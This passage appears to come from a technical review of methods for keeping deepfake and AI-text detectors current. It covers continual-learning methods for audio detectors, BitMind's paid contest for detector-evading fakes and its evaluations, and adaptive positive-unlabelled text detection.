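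On EVDA, RegO's average EER was 6.34%, compared with 8.72% for training on new data alone. Chen and colleagues report a 21.3% improvement over RWM, an earlier method designed for audio. But plain EWC did better than RWM in their test, with an EER of 7.68%, and RegO's improvement over EWC is 17%. Replaying all the old audio gave 3.61%, so the ban on storing audio still led to a much higher error rate. On the telephone recordings from ASVspoof 2021, RegO's EER was 15.7%, about twice the 8.0% with full replay.

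### RAIS: choosing varied clips to keep

Febrinanto, Moore and colleagues, in *Rehearsal with Auxiliary-Informed Sampling for Audio Deepfake Detection*, presented a replay method called RAIS in August 2025. Most replay methods know only whether a stored clip is real or fake. RAIS also tries to cover different kinds of voice and recording, without anyone labelling them:

1. While the detector trains, a small extra network sorts each clip into one of 90 groups, 45 for fakes and 45 for genuine speech. Its training objective pushes it to use all the groups about equally, and it can't alter the detector's own features.
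2. Give each clip a score, the average of the detector's confidence in its verdict and the extra network's confidence in the group.
3. Divide a memory of 512 clips equally among the collections so far, with 80% of the places for fakes.
4. Fill the places by taking the highest-scoring clip from each group in turn.
5. Train on the next collection together with the stored clips, then repeat.

The memory takes up about 50 megabytes, compared with more than 50 gigabytes for all the audio. Febrinanto and colleagues tested RAIS on five collections in sequence: ASVspoof 2019, data from a 2020 voice conversion contest, clips of public figures, a Chinese collection called CFAD, and speech they generated with OpenAI's text-to-speech service.

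| Method | Old clips stored | Average EER after all five |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the first collection only | None | 9.74% |
| Training on each new collection alone | None | 4.59% |
| Learning without Forgetting, the best method without stored audio | None | 3.00% |
| Replay of the clips closest to the average of their class | 512 | 2.10% |
| RAIS | 256 | 2.23% |
| RAIS | 512 | 1.95% |
| Training on everything at once | All | 1.77% |

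Keeping a few hundred clips clearly worked, but the evidence that RAIS chooses them better than the simpler selection rule is weaker. RAIS leads by 0.14 points, and the standard deviation over three runs was 0.11 for RAIS and 0.07 for the simpler rule. By the fifth collection, each collection has only about 102 places in the memory, of which about 20 go to genuine speech, so the memory can't hold even one clip from each of the 45 genuine groups.

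The average also depends heavily on one collection, CFAD, which contributes 1.64 of RAIS's 1.95 points. Every method had an EER of about 8% or more on CFAD, including the detector trained on everything. Nearly every method had an EER close to zero on the OpenAI speech, but all the genuine clips there came from one person reading aloud, so a detector could have learned to recognise that reader instead of traces of synthesis.

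### Pseudo-fakes in place of old audio

Li, Li and Hong (2025), in *Continual Audio Deepfake Detection via Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, keep a record of what the old detector classified as fake without storing old audio. The record is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes the detector classify almost any genuine clip as fake when added to it.

1. Convert each genuine clip into features with the early layers of a speech model. These layers never change.
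2. Search for one small pattern p that, when added to the features of genuine clips, makes the current detector classify at least 80% of them as fake.
3. Store p and discard the old audio.
4. When a new collection arrives, add a randomly chosen stored pattern to the features of the new genuine clips, and label the results as fake.
5. Train on these pseudo-fakes and the new data together, with a penalty if the new detector's responses to the pseudo-fakes or the genuine clips move away from the old detector's.

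Each pattern probably takes up less than a megabyte. Li and colleagues tested the method on three collections in two orders. The table shows the EER on each after the last update.

| Order of training | Method | ASVspoof 2019 | CFAD | ASVspoof 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, CFAD, ASVspoof 5 | New data only | 17.3% | 27.9% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| 2019, CFAD, ASVspoof 5 | Pseudo-fakes | 2.4% | 13.0% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
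| ASVspoof 5, CFAD, 2019 | New data only | 1.5% | 16.6% | 14.6% | 10.9% |
| ASVspoof 5, CFAD, 2019 | Pseudo-fakes | 1.6% | 13.1% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| All three at once | All data | 2.9% | 4.9% | 4.4% | 4.1% |

The method cut the average error by 48% in one order and by 22% in the other, but never came close to the results of training on everything. In the chronological order, it also raised the error on the newest collection from 2.8% to 9.5%, a drawback for an operator who is updating the detector because new fakes are getting through.

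### Traceback translators

Gottardis, Tamiazzo and Milani (2026), in *Traceback Translators Against Forgetting in Continual Fake Speech Detection*, published in July, leave the detector alone. Their detector, trained on ASVspoof 2019, reduces a short stretch of audio to 128 numbers and then classifies them. For a new collection, they insert a small network, the translator, between these two stages:

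1. Freeze the whole detector.
2. Pass new clips through the detector to get their 128 numbers, x.
3. Calculate y = x + f(x), where f is a small trainable network, and give y to the old classifier.
4. Train f until the new genuine clips have roughly the same average and spread as the old genuine ones, and the new fakes the same as the old fakes, while the classifier also gets the labels right.

The translator has about 21,000 weights, compared with 11 million for the whole detector. The table shows equal error rates (EERs) for three new collections, with the original detector as the starting point for each.

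| Update | FakeOrReal | Public figures | Mandarin (ADD 2022) | ASVspoof 2019 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 50.3% | 62.9% | 9.7% |
| Retraining everything on the new collection | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 43–72% |
| Translator | 11.4% | 10.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

The last column shows no forgetting, but it matches the original detector's result exactly, which suggests that Gottardis and colleagues tested the old clips without a translator. A deployed detector would therefore have to decide for each clip whether to apply a translator, and which one. SOYO, the image method that chooses among stored adjustments, often chose the wrong one.

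An earlier method, which retrains the detector while limiting how much it forgets, had EERs of 4.2% on FakeOrReal and 1.6% on the public-figure collection, but its EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose from 11.1% to between 13.6% and 15.4%. For both collections, its average error over old and new data was slightly lower than the translator's, though the two methods started from different detectors.

The next table compares what an operator has to keep and retrain.

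| Method | What it keeps from earlier data | What it retrains |
|---|---|---|
| RAIS | 512 clips, about 50 megabytes | The detector and a small grouping network |
| RegO | A map of important weights for each collection, and the earlier update direction | All the weights, with restrictions |
| Pseudo-fakes | One pattern per collection, and the previous detector | Everything after the early layers |
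| Traceback translators | The old clips' features (128 numbers for each stretch of audio) and the original detector | About 21,000 weights for each new collection |

Of these, only RAIS keeps recordings of people's voices. Most of the clips in its memory are fake, partly to protect privacy, but some are genuine.

### Order, length and the age of the data

The order of training matters even when the method stays the same. On EVDA, the network that trained on each collection in turn was tested on ASVspoof 2019 several times before it had trained on that collection. Its EER was 10.6% after the second update. A third update, on low-quality Mandarin recordings, raised the EER to 44.4%, and a fourth, on ASVspoof 2015, lowered it to 6.3%. EVDA's order is not chronological, since two collections from 2022 come before the one from 2015.

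Forgetting also increases when a detector learns in more steps. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Continual Learning for Robust Deepfake Audio Classification*, trained a detector on the same six synthesis methods in two steps and in three. The EER was 3.17% with two steps and 6.47% with three, compared with 2.07% when it learned all six at once. Tests on a sequence of three or five collections therefore provide little evidence of how a detector would perform if it were updated monthly for years.

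Xiao and Vu (2026), in *What Affects the Performance of Fake Audio Detection?*, ran the longest sequence, with 19 synthesisers. Ten of them had different designs but were trained on the same recordings of one reader. After training on at most two of the ten, detectors usually had an EER close to zero on the rest. Among synthesisers of similar design trained on different recordings, one was somewhat hard for every detector. A synthesiser's training data thus affects detection at least as much as its design does. A benchmark can list many synthesisers that are nearly the same to detect, much as Pagon and colleagues found for images and video. Fine-tuning an open voice model on new recordings may also change its output more than the unchanged design suggests, which could help explain why one copy of YourTTS was so hard to detect.

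Xiao and Vu also compared update methods under two orders. Random replay was the steadiest. Learning without Forgetting, which penalises a detector when its outputs drift from those of its previous version, did much worse in one order than the other for the two smaller detectors. A method that assumes all genuine speech is alike was unstable with the largest detector, but became steadier when the genuine clips came from only three speakers instead of more than 2,000.

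That last result is also a reason for caution about RegO and the pseudo-fake method, since both rely on genuine speech staying much the same. The 2021 deepfake task showed how badly detectors can perform when genuine speech changes. A bank could easily test this assumption, because it has plenty of genuine calls from different phones and regions.

The newest collection in EVDA dates from 2022, and the most recent synthesiser in Febrinanto and colleagues' sequence is an OpenAI service from 2023. In the published results covered here, none of the four update methods was tested on a speech model released in 2025 or 2026.

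### Resemble AI's June 2026 update

Vendors do test on newer synthesisers, though they publish less detail. Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and detection, announced a new detector on June 22, 2026. Its *Audio DFD model update* (2026) reports that the equal error rate fell from 7% to 4%. In a test with 1,000 genuine clips and 1,000 fakes, the new detector would wrongly flag 40 genuine clips and miss 40 fakes, instead of 70 of each. The update also reports that accuracy on internet calls with lost data packets, a common kind of phone audio, rose from 88% to 94%, which halves the errors.

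The announcement names one new synthesiser, NVIDIA's Magpie TTS, and reports a 99% detection rate for it, but no false positive rate. It gives no earlier figure for Magpie, so the gain from the update is unknown. It also doesn't specify whether the detector had been trained on Magpie's output.

Resemble AI also reports that 96% of its detector's flags are correct (precision) and that the detector catches 94% of fakes (recall). If the test had equal numbers of real and fake clips, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.9%. At a call centre where one call in 100 is fake, only about 20% of the detector's flags would then be correct.

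Another of the company's detectors, DETECT-3B Omni, has an EER of 0.45% on ASVspoof 5, according to the list in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*. The 0.45% and 4% figures come from different models and tests, but the gap is a reason to ask a vendor for results on recent synthesisers and real phone audio rather than a leaderboard score.

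## A competition that pays for fakes the detector misses

The methods for updating image and voice detectors all start after someone has collected output from a new generator. In automated attack generation, a program or a group of people keeps producing fakes that the current detector misses, and the developer trains the next version on them.

Researchers have built small versions of this competition in the laboratory. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes PROBE, which adjusts an existing diffusion generator using a detector's scores. The generator makes an image from random noise and a text prompt, the detector estimates the probability that the image is fake, and training changes the generator to lower that probability. A second term in the objective penalises images that look wrong, since the generator could otherwise drift into implausible pictures that fool the detector but that nobody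 would post. *SPARED* (2026) trains an image-editing attacker and a detector in turns. It argues that a fixed dataset can't contain fakes harder than those needed to fool the detectors that existed when it was made.

PROBE explores only what its starting generator can produce, so it can't cover a new design. People can bring in a new generator the day it is released. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST ran a pilot with one task for text generators and another for detectors, and it lists similar image and audio challenges as upcoming (NIST, 2025). BitMind runs such a contest continuously and pays contestants.

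### How the competition works

BitMind's contest runs on Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for performing AI tasks, so the value of the prizes depends on TAO's price. In March 2026 the network had 128 active contests, called subnets, with up to 256 participants each, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Participants who do the work ("miners") receive 41% of a subnet's payments, those who grade it ("validators") receive another 41%, and the subnet's owner receives 18%.

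The contest for deepfakes is Subnet 34. As Miyachi and Uys and the company's own posts describe it, it works as follows:

1. Validators send text prompts to the miners who make fakes.
2. Each miner answers with an image or video from a generator of their choice.
3. Validators check that the item matches the prompt and examine its C2PA metadata, a signed record of how a file was made.
4. Items that pass go into a public collection called GAS-Station.
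5. Other miners submit trained detectors. An entrance exam removes the weak ones, and the rest face a mixture of public benchmarks, a private set and recent GAS-Station items.
6. The makers of fakes earn a further, delayed payment that rises with the share of their items that fool the current detectors.
7. The best detector for each medium takes that round's whole reward, and BitMind builds its product on it.

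If a competition pays for fakes that fool detectors, a miner could submit a genuine photograph and call it AI-generated. Every good detector would rate it as real, so the miner would earn the top reward and the training data would gain a mislabelled item. Miyachi (2026), in *How BitMind's Self-Evolving Detection System Works*, gives this as one reason for the metadata check.

Another trick is to both make fakes and detect them. When miners ran their detectors on their own servers, someone doing both could have kept a list of their fakes and looked each one up. BitMind's *GAS* (2024) explains that miners must now submit the detector itself, which prevents this. The change also ended denial-of-service attacks and keeps customers' files off miners' machines.

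A strict metadata check would exclude many of the fakes that open-weight generators produce, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the metadata out. Miyachi and Uys call the check strict, but they also describe the released images as carrying C2PA data "where available", and those images include output from named open models. The video collection comes mostly from leading commercial generators, so the contest may give BitMind less warning of a new open-weight video model than of a commercial one.

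A new winner also raises the bar for the next one. BitMind gives the score that a challenger must beat as

T(x) = max(S + ε, (S + boost)·e^(−kx))

where S is the leader's score, x is the time since it took the lead, ε is a minimum margin such as 0.01, and k sets how fast the bar falls. The boost is 2.5 times the leader's improvement over the previous best, up to 0.05. Suppose a detector scores 0.87 and the previous best was 0.85. The bar jumps to 0.92, then falls to 0.88 over about a week. This stops a miner from taking the prize with a marginal improvement, but it can also delay a real one: the bar would take about half a week to fall to 0.90.

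### Why the score multiplies two things

Miyachi and Uys give each submitted detector's score as

s = (M^1.2 · C^1.8)^(1/3)

M measures discrimination, or how well the detector separates real from fake. It is a rescaled Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which comes from the counts of fakes caught (TP), fakes missed (FN), genuine items passed (TN) and genuine items flagged (FP):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

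MCC is harder to game than accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set of 79 fake images and 21 real ones. A detector that calls every image fake is 79% accurate on it but has an MCC of 0.

C measures calibration, or whether the detector's probabilities can be taken literally. BitMind calculates it by inverting and rescaling the Brier score so that higher is better. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the estimated probability that an item is fake and y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine item. A detector that gives a genuine photograph a 99% probability of being fake has a squared error of 0.98 on that item, while one that gives it 60% has a squared error of 0.36. The Brier score also gets worse when a detector makes more mistakes, so C overlaps somewhat with M.

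Multiplying the two makes it hard to win on one of them alone. This example uses made-up values:

| Detector | M | C | Weighted average (0.4·M + 0.6·C) | BitMind's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good at separating, badly calibrated | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| B, mediocre at both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Detector A loses clearly because BitMind multiplies the two terms. It would win narrowly if BitMind added them. With multiplication, a detector with C = 0 would score 0 regardless of M.

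Calibration matters here because BitMind flags everything that scores above a fixed threshold of 0.5, and a detector with a high AUC can still miss many fakes at that threshold, as FOX did. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 commercial, open-source and general-purpose models at their default thresholds and found the same problem in some of those that best ranked fakes above real items.

BitMind's own product is still miscalibrated despite the reward. In a test with the 36 generators of AI-GenBench, its image detector had an AUC above 0.96 on each generator but caught only 86.3% of the fakes overall. On LaMa, which fills in part of a real picture, it had an AUC of 0.980 but caught only 41% of the fakes. On a large set of face swaps, some sharpened by an enhancement tool, it had an AUC of 0.946 but was only 67.8% accurate. BitMind fine-tunes the winning detector and adds to it before release,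 so these changes may cause some of the miscalibration.

### Hours for the test, months for the product

Validators refresh the test items about every four hours, so output from a new generator can enter the contest on the day the generator is released. Miyachi and Uys conclude that the training data for each exported version of the detector is only days behind the newest generators.

Customers wait longer because a miner first has to train a detector on the new fakes, that detector has to win a round, and BitMind has to fine-tune and release it. Miyachi wrote in January 2026 that the company deploys the top models every week, but the July paper evaluates the version of April 15, 2026, and reports that BitMind's paid service was still running that version when the paper came out. The paper includes data up to July 8, so the detector in use was at least 12 weeks old. BitMind may have kept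 it in service so that outsiders could check the results.

The product's image detector has 1.11 billion parameters and combines four networks. Three follow the design of winning submissions, and BitMind added the fourth, DINOv3, a general-purpose model that FOX also uses. Two other detectors handle video, one of which handles only footage of people.

### The back-test

To test whether the process keeps the detector current, Miyachi and Uys ran three dated versions of the image detector on one fixed set of 25,099 images. They did the same for the general video detector on a set of videos. The fakes came from recent generators that were not in the November 2025 version's training data. The video set included Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6.

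| Version | Image AUC | Version | Video AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2025 | 0.842 | November 7, 2025 | 0.864 |
| January 11, 2026 | 0.891 | January 29, 2026 | 0.904 |
| April 15, 2026 | 0.902 | April 15, 2026 | 0.936 |

Most of the gain on images came in the first two months.

The test favored the later versions, which had trained on output from the same generator families, though not on the test items themselves. Only the November scores therefore measure how well a detector handles generators that were absent from its training data. The other scores in the table measure how much of the lost performance BitMind recovered once it had samples, as Miyachi and Uys acknowledge.

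The table also can't separate the effect of fresh data from that of better networks, because each version builds on a different contest winner and the winners' designs may differ. Training the April design without the most recent months of data would separate the two effects, but Miyachi and Uys leave that to future work.

The back-test also lacks a comparison that matters more to anyone deciding whether to copy the idea. It compares BitMind's process with doing nothing for five months, but not with collecting samples from each new generator and retraining, which any team can do and which Pellegrini and colleagues did with their simulated updates. The back-test therefore doesn't measure what paying attackers adds.

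BitMind was also testing its own product. It published its testing software, and outsiders can submit files to its service, but the detector's weights are private. The results for competing detectors come from other publications, which sometimes used different test conditions. Overlap between training and test data is another risk for a company that collects media continuously. Miyachi and Uys searched their face-video benchmarks for near-copies of training clips and excluded the ones they found from the reported results. Putting those clips back changed the AUC by at most 0.017.

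### The forward test

Miyachi and Uys also tested the April detectors on GAS-Station items that miners made from June 22 to July 8, more than two months after BitMind finished the detectors. None of these items existed when the detectors were trained, so this test avoids the main weakness of the back-test.

| Week starting | Images | Share flagged | Videos | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | 6,751 | 92.9% | 7,194 | 78.9% |
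| June 29 | 7,234 | 92.0% | 6,924 | 80.5% |
| July 6 (to July 8) | 2,083 | 91.7% | 2,921 | 81.4% |
| All | 16,068 | 92.3% | 17,039 | 80.0% |

These are good results against fakes from people with a financial reason to beat detection. But GAS-Station contains no genuine media, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

The new fakes came through the same contest, with the same kind of prompts and checks, as the fakes that shaped the April version. Pangram's detector did far better on the company's own GPT-5.4 samples than on outsiders' abstracts, and BitMind's could likewise do worse on fakes from outside the contest. GAS-Station files also reach the validators directly from the miners, whereas most fakes in circulation have passed through a platform's compression.

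It is also unclear how hard the miners were trying. If the payments were producing increasingly difficult fakes, recall should have dropped each week unless the detector generalised very well. It fell by about one point for images and rose for video. Perhaps the detector did generalise, or perhaps most miners ran popular generators and collected whatever reward resulted. A breakdown by generator, or the rate at which these fakes fooled the newest submitted detectors, would help settle this, but Miyachi and Uys report neither. Three weeks is also a short period. GAS-Station's public release covers ten weeks, all after April 15, and scoring every week would have shown better how quickly the detector becomes outdated.

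### Results on other people's fakes

Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of suspicious media from social networks, includes genuine items, unlike the forward test. On its 814 videos, BitMind's general video detector had an AUC of 0.822, against 0.79 for the best commercial detector in the original study. At the 0.5 threshold, it caught 224 of 385 fakes (58%) and flagged 59 of 429 genuine clips (14%). At a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of genuine clips, it caught 24% of the fakes.

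Applied to 10,000 videos of which 500 are fake, those rates would give the following results:

| | Threshold of 0.5 | 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught (of 500) | 291 | 118 |
| Genuine videos flagged (of 9,500) | 1,307 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 55% |

Neither setting would suit a platform that removes videos automatically. The forward test reached 80% recall at the first setting, so a platform that wanted that recall might wrongly flag roughly one genuine video in seven. The rate for other genuine footage could be lower, since people submitted many of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 clips because they looked suspicious. Results were better for images, with 58% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

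*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) reports a small outside test of BitMind's free public tool and two similar tools on 90 fake and 60 genuine images. BitMind's tool passed 92% of the genuine images but caught only 52% of the fakes. An experienced investigator looking at the same images without any tool caught 94%.

The misses were uneven across generators. The tool caught 14 of 20 faces from diffusion models and 7 of 10 face swaps, but only 4 of 10 images from StyleGAN3, 4 of 10 from StarGAN2, and none of 10 from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. Ten images are too few for a precise rate, since a detector that caught a quarter of all HeyGen images would still miss ten in a row about 6% of the time. StyleGAN3 and StarGAN2 are old generators, so a contest that attracts images from the newest generators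 doesn't guarantee good coverage of older ones. Rettinger and colleagues published their results in early March, before the April version existed. Miyachi and Uys cite the test and accept its finding of low recall.

### What the average hid about Hourglass

The April image detector did extremely well on a panel of 21 generators from the Community Forensics benchmark, with an AUC of 0.991 over all 51,836 images. For 18 of the 21 generators, its AUC was at least 0.999. The three hardest were these:

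| Generator | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly Image 2 | 0.997 | 94.5% |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.990 | 91.9% |
| Hourglass | 0.856 | 68.1% |
| *All 21 together* | *0.991* | *96.6%* |

The detector's balanced accuracy was 99% or more on 18 generators, so it can have flagged at most about 2% of the genuine images used with them. If it flagged a similar share of the genuine images in the Hourglass test, it caught only 36% to 38% of the Hourglass images. An operator who saw only the pooled AUC would have no reason to suspect such a low detection rate on one generator. Requiring an AUC of 0.95 on each generator before release would have stopped this version.

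Hourglass was the largest single group in the test, with 4,000 images, so the pooled figure would have looked even better if every generator had counted equally.

Miyachi and Uys suspect that the detector misses Hourglass's images because the generator has no VAE decoder, and they expect the contest to close such gaps once generators of this type enter it. But Hourglass was presented in 2024 and still got past the detector in April 2026, although a miner could in theory have earned a good reward by answering prompts with it or a similar generator.

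The rules may explain why nobody closed the gap. Validators ask for media that match a text prompt, so a generator that can't follow prompts can't enter, however well it fools detectors. Miners also have little reason to set up an obscure research model if a popular service earns enough. On the detector side, the winner takes the whole reward, so a detector that excels on one neglected type of fake but is average on the others earns nothing. Miyachi and Uys mention a future scheme that would keep several complementary specialist detectors from one round to the next.

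### Why routing by image quality failed

BitMind's image detector averages the outputs of its four networks. Miyachi and Uys tested each network alone on about 97,000 images that included 31 kinds of fake.

| Network | AUC on all images | AUC on its worst kind of fake | Kinds of fake with AUC below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.887 | 0.586 | 10 |
| EVA-L | 0.898 | 0.778 | 8 |
| CLIP | 0.922 | 0.802 | 2 |
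| DINOv3 | 0.889 | 0.211 | 7 |
| All four averaged | 0.934 | 0.851 | 0 |

The combination beats the best single network by only 0.012. It helps more in the worst cases, because the networks fail on different fakes. DINOv3, for example, rated most of the FaceForensics++ face swaps as more genuine than real images, while ConvNeXt-L and EVA-L had AUCs of about 0.95 on them. Some single network beat the combination on 23 of the 31 kinds of fake, but an operator can't know which network to trust for an image of unknown origin.

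An operator can measure image quality, though, and one network, ConvNeXt-L, did better than the combination on damaged images. Its AUC was 0.83 against 0.73 on face swaps shrunk to a low resolution, and 0.82 against 0.79 on heavily compressed ones. Miyachi and Uys therefore tried sending each image to the networks that suited its quality. This raised the AUC within each quality level, but the routed detector was no better with a single threshold for all images.

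Different networks put their scores on different scales, which is how both results can be true. Here is a made-up example with eight images:

| | Scores of genuine images | Scores of fakes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, sent to network 1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 |
| Damaged images, sent to network 2 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9 | 1 |
| All eight images together | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.81 |

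Each network perfectly separates fake from genuine among its own images, but no single threshold classifies all eight images correctly. A threshold of 0.3 catches all four fakes but also flags both damaged genuine images, while a threshold of 0.75 flags no genuine images but misses both clean fakes. Averaging all four networks on every image avoids this problem because every score comes from the same calculation.

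An operator could instead convert the scores to percentiles, as Nakajima and Mizuno did with their 23 text detectors, but with a separate set of genuine images for each level of quality. A score of 0.99 would then always mean "higher than 99% of genuine images in this condition". This would need a reliable measure of quality and plenty of damaged genuine images. Miyachi and Uys don't report trying it, and suggest training the networks on damaged images instead, as the leading teams did in the 2026 contest on degraded face swaps.

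## Adapting a text detector to the unlabelled texts it receives

BitMind pays people to supply fakes, but a company that runs a text detector already receives new AI writing every day. That writing arrives unlabelled and mixed with human writing. Test-time adaptation uses this mixture to adjust the detector while it is in use. Ren and colleagues, who found that Pangram caught only 34% of abstracts written by GPT-5.4, built and tested a detector that adapts this way.

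### Why the developer moves first

Ren and colleagues describe detection as a game in which the developer always moves first and evaders respond to each published version. The developer would do better to adjust the detector after the evader has written the text.

Ordinary retraining needs labels, so it can't use the unlabelled texts a detector receives. Pangram sees the texts that customers submit but doesn't know who or what wrote them. It has to learn which models and humanizers people are using, generate labelled examples with them, and retrain on those examples. These steps delay the update, and a new language model causes the same delay even if nobody is trying to evade detection.

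The operator does have a large number of texts, many of them from the same few tools. Ren and colleagues recall a *New York Times* story about two professors who asked students to admit to using AI without permission. An unusually large share of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize", which would have proved nothing in a single reply, and the professors concluded that students had used AI to write the apologies.

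### The limit on any detector

The limit on balanced accuracy mentioned earlier, (1 + TV)/2, comes from a short calculation. Let S be the set of texts that a detector calls human. Write H(S) for the share of all human text that falls in S, and A(S) for the share of all AI text that does. The detector is right about H(S) of human texts and 1 − A(S) of AI texts, so its balanced accuracy is

½·H(S) + ½·(1 − A(S)) = ½ + ½·(H(S) − A(S))

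The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between H(S) and A(S) over all sets S. Balanced accuracy therefore can't exceed (1 + TV)/2. If TV = 0.4, the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy of 70%.

Here is a made-up case with three kinds of text:

| | Plain | Mixed | Polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human texts | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of AI texts | 20% | 20% | 60% |

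The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, or ½·(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.4. The best detector labels polished texts as AI and the rest as human. It correctly classifies 80% of human texts and 60% of AI texts, an average of 70%.

The limit is stricter for an operator who can accept few false alarms. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. With TV = 0.4 and a false positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 41% and can be far lower. In the made-up case, an operator held to that 1% could flag only one polished text in 20 and would catch 3% of AI texts.

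*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) estimated that TV was shrinking as language models improved, and argued that detection would become steadily harder. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that a detector can often judge many texts together, such as all the posts from one Twitter account. In the made-up case, if the detector judges ten texts from one source and calls the source AI when at least four are polished, it is right about 91% of the time instead of 70%. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

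A batch of submissions doesn't come from one source, so this remedy doesn't carry over directly. Adaptation shows a detector what the new AI text looks like, which helps it get closer to the limit on how accurately it can classify a single text but doesn't change that limit.

The limit seems far away at present. When Ren and colleagues trained and tested detectors on text from the same language model, balanced accuracy was above 89% for every model, even on single sentences. By the formula, TV was at least 0.78.

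### Learning from human text and an unlabelled batch

The adaptive detector trains on texts known to be human-written, which are easy to find among older writing, and on an unlabelled batch of recent submissions. Researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning because only one class has labels.

In principle, the developer can consider only classifiers that pass every known human text, and choose the one that passes the smallest share of the unlabelled batch. Suppose a batch of 1,000 texts contains 600 by people. A classifier that passes all human writing must pass at least those 600, so if it passes 700, it has let 100 AI texts through, and if it passes only 600, it has caught every AI text. The developer doesn't need to know in advance how many of the texts are human, or which generator wrote the rest.

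This argument holds only if some classifier can separate the two kinds of text and the human texts in the batch resemble the known human texts. If those human texts differ from the known ones, the same rule pushes the classifier to flag them.

Real data are limited and noisy, so Ren and colleagues used a practical method from *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Saurabh Garg and colleagues, 2021). The method first estimates what share of the batch humans wrote.

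The detector scores every text for how human it looks. Suppose 40% of the known human texts score above some cut-off, but only 24% of the unlabelled batch does. If the whole batch were human, about 40% of it should score above the cut-off too. The human share of the batch is therefore at most 24/40, or 60%.

It is "at most" because some AI texts may also score in that range. With α for the human share of the batch, the shares in the range are related by

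share of batch = α · share of human texts + (1 − α) · share of AI texts

If AI texts account for 2 of the 24 points, the true human share is 22/40, or 55%. The best range contains no AI text, which makes the estimate exact.

Garg and colleagues look for such a range by trying every cut-off and taking the lowest ratio, with a penalty for ranges that contain few texts. Without the penalty, chance would often decide the result. With 1,000 known human texts, a range that holds 1% of them contains only ten, and its ratio could easily be off by a third.

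### Alternating between estimating and training

The estimate depends on the detector's scores, and the detector needs the estimate to train well. The method therefore improves them in turn:

1. Train the detector to tell the known human texts from the batch, treating the whole batch as AI-written. This is wrong for many texts, but it gives a first set of scores.
2. Estimate the human share of the batch, using known human texts and batch texts kept out of training.
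3. Rank the batch by how human each text looks, and set aside the top part, equal in size to the estimated human share.
4. Train for one pass on the known human texts against the rest of the batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the detector's errors stop falling.

If the developer estimates that 60% of a batch of 1,000 texts are human, they set aside 600 texts in step 3 and treat the other 400 as AI-written in step 4. As the detector improves, the next estimate becomes more accurate, which leaves fewer human texts among those treated as AI-written. Without step 3, a large network would memorise the batch's human texts as AI-written.

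Garg and colleagues tested the method on unlabelled data in which half of the items were positive. Its estimate of the positive share was off by about 1 percentage point for film reviews. For a set of small photographs, the estimate was off by 3 points with one network and by 23 with a much simpler one, so the method needs a network that suits the data.

Ren and colleagues applied the method to DistilBERT, a small language model, and built a hybrid version that also trains on old labelled AI text. Both versions adapted to a batch from the same source as the test texts, but not to the test texts themselves, so the results show how an adapted detector handles new texts from the same source.

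### Results on unfamiliar language models

The main tests used scientific abstracts from the preprint site arXiv and a language model's rewrite of each. The detectors judged single sentences, except in the comparisons with Pangram.

Ren and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar generators using three open-weight language models (gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-Next) as well as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5. A supervised detector trained on Llama 3.3's text caught 55% of the sentences by gpt-oss-120b. Adaptive detectors that had received unlabelled gpt-oss-120b text caught more than 90%, about as many as a supervised detector trained on labelled gpt-oss-120b text.

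As in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, detectors transferred better between models that write alike. Ren and colleagues measured similarity by how often a simple classifier confused two models' sentences, and this measure had a correlation of 0.755 with how well detection transferred. Supervised detectors also did better when both models belonged to Google's Gemini family.

The zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC below 0.5 on GPT-5.5's abstracts, which is worse than guessing. ConDA, an earlier adaptation method, worked well on the language model whose unlabelled text it had received but poorly on other new ones. An operator therefore has to repeat the adaptation as the texts the detector receives change.

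Ren and colleagues ran a second set of tests on RAID, a public collection of more than 6 million human and AI texts in several genres. The table covers four older open-weight models, and its first column of figures gives the range for supervised detectors trained on one of the other three.

| Generator tested | Recall, supervised | Recall, adaptive | Human texts flagged, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
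| GPT-2 | 46–85% | 97% | 10% |
| LLaMA chat | 47–97% | 99% | 5% |
| MPT | 41–97% | 97% | 3% |
| MPT chat | 42–90% | 99% | 13% |

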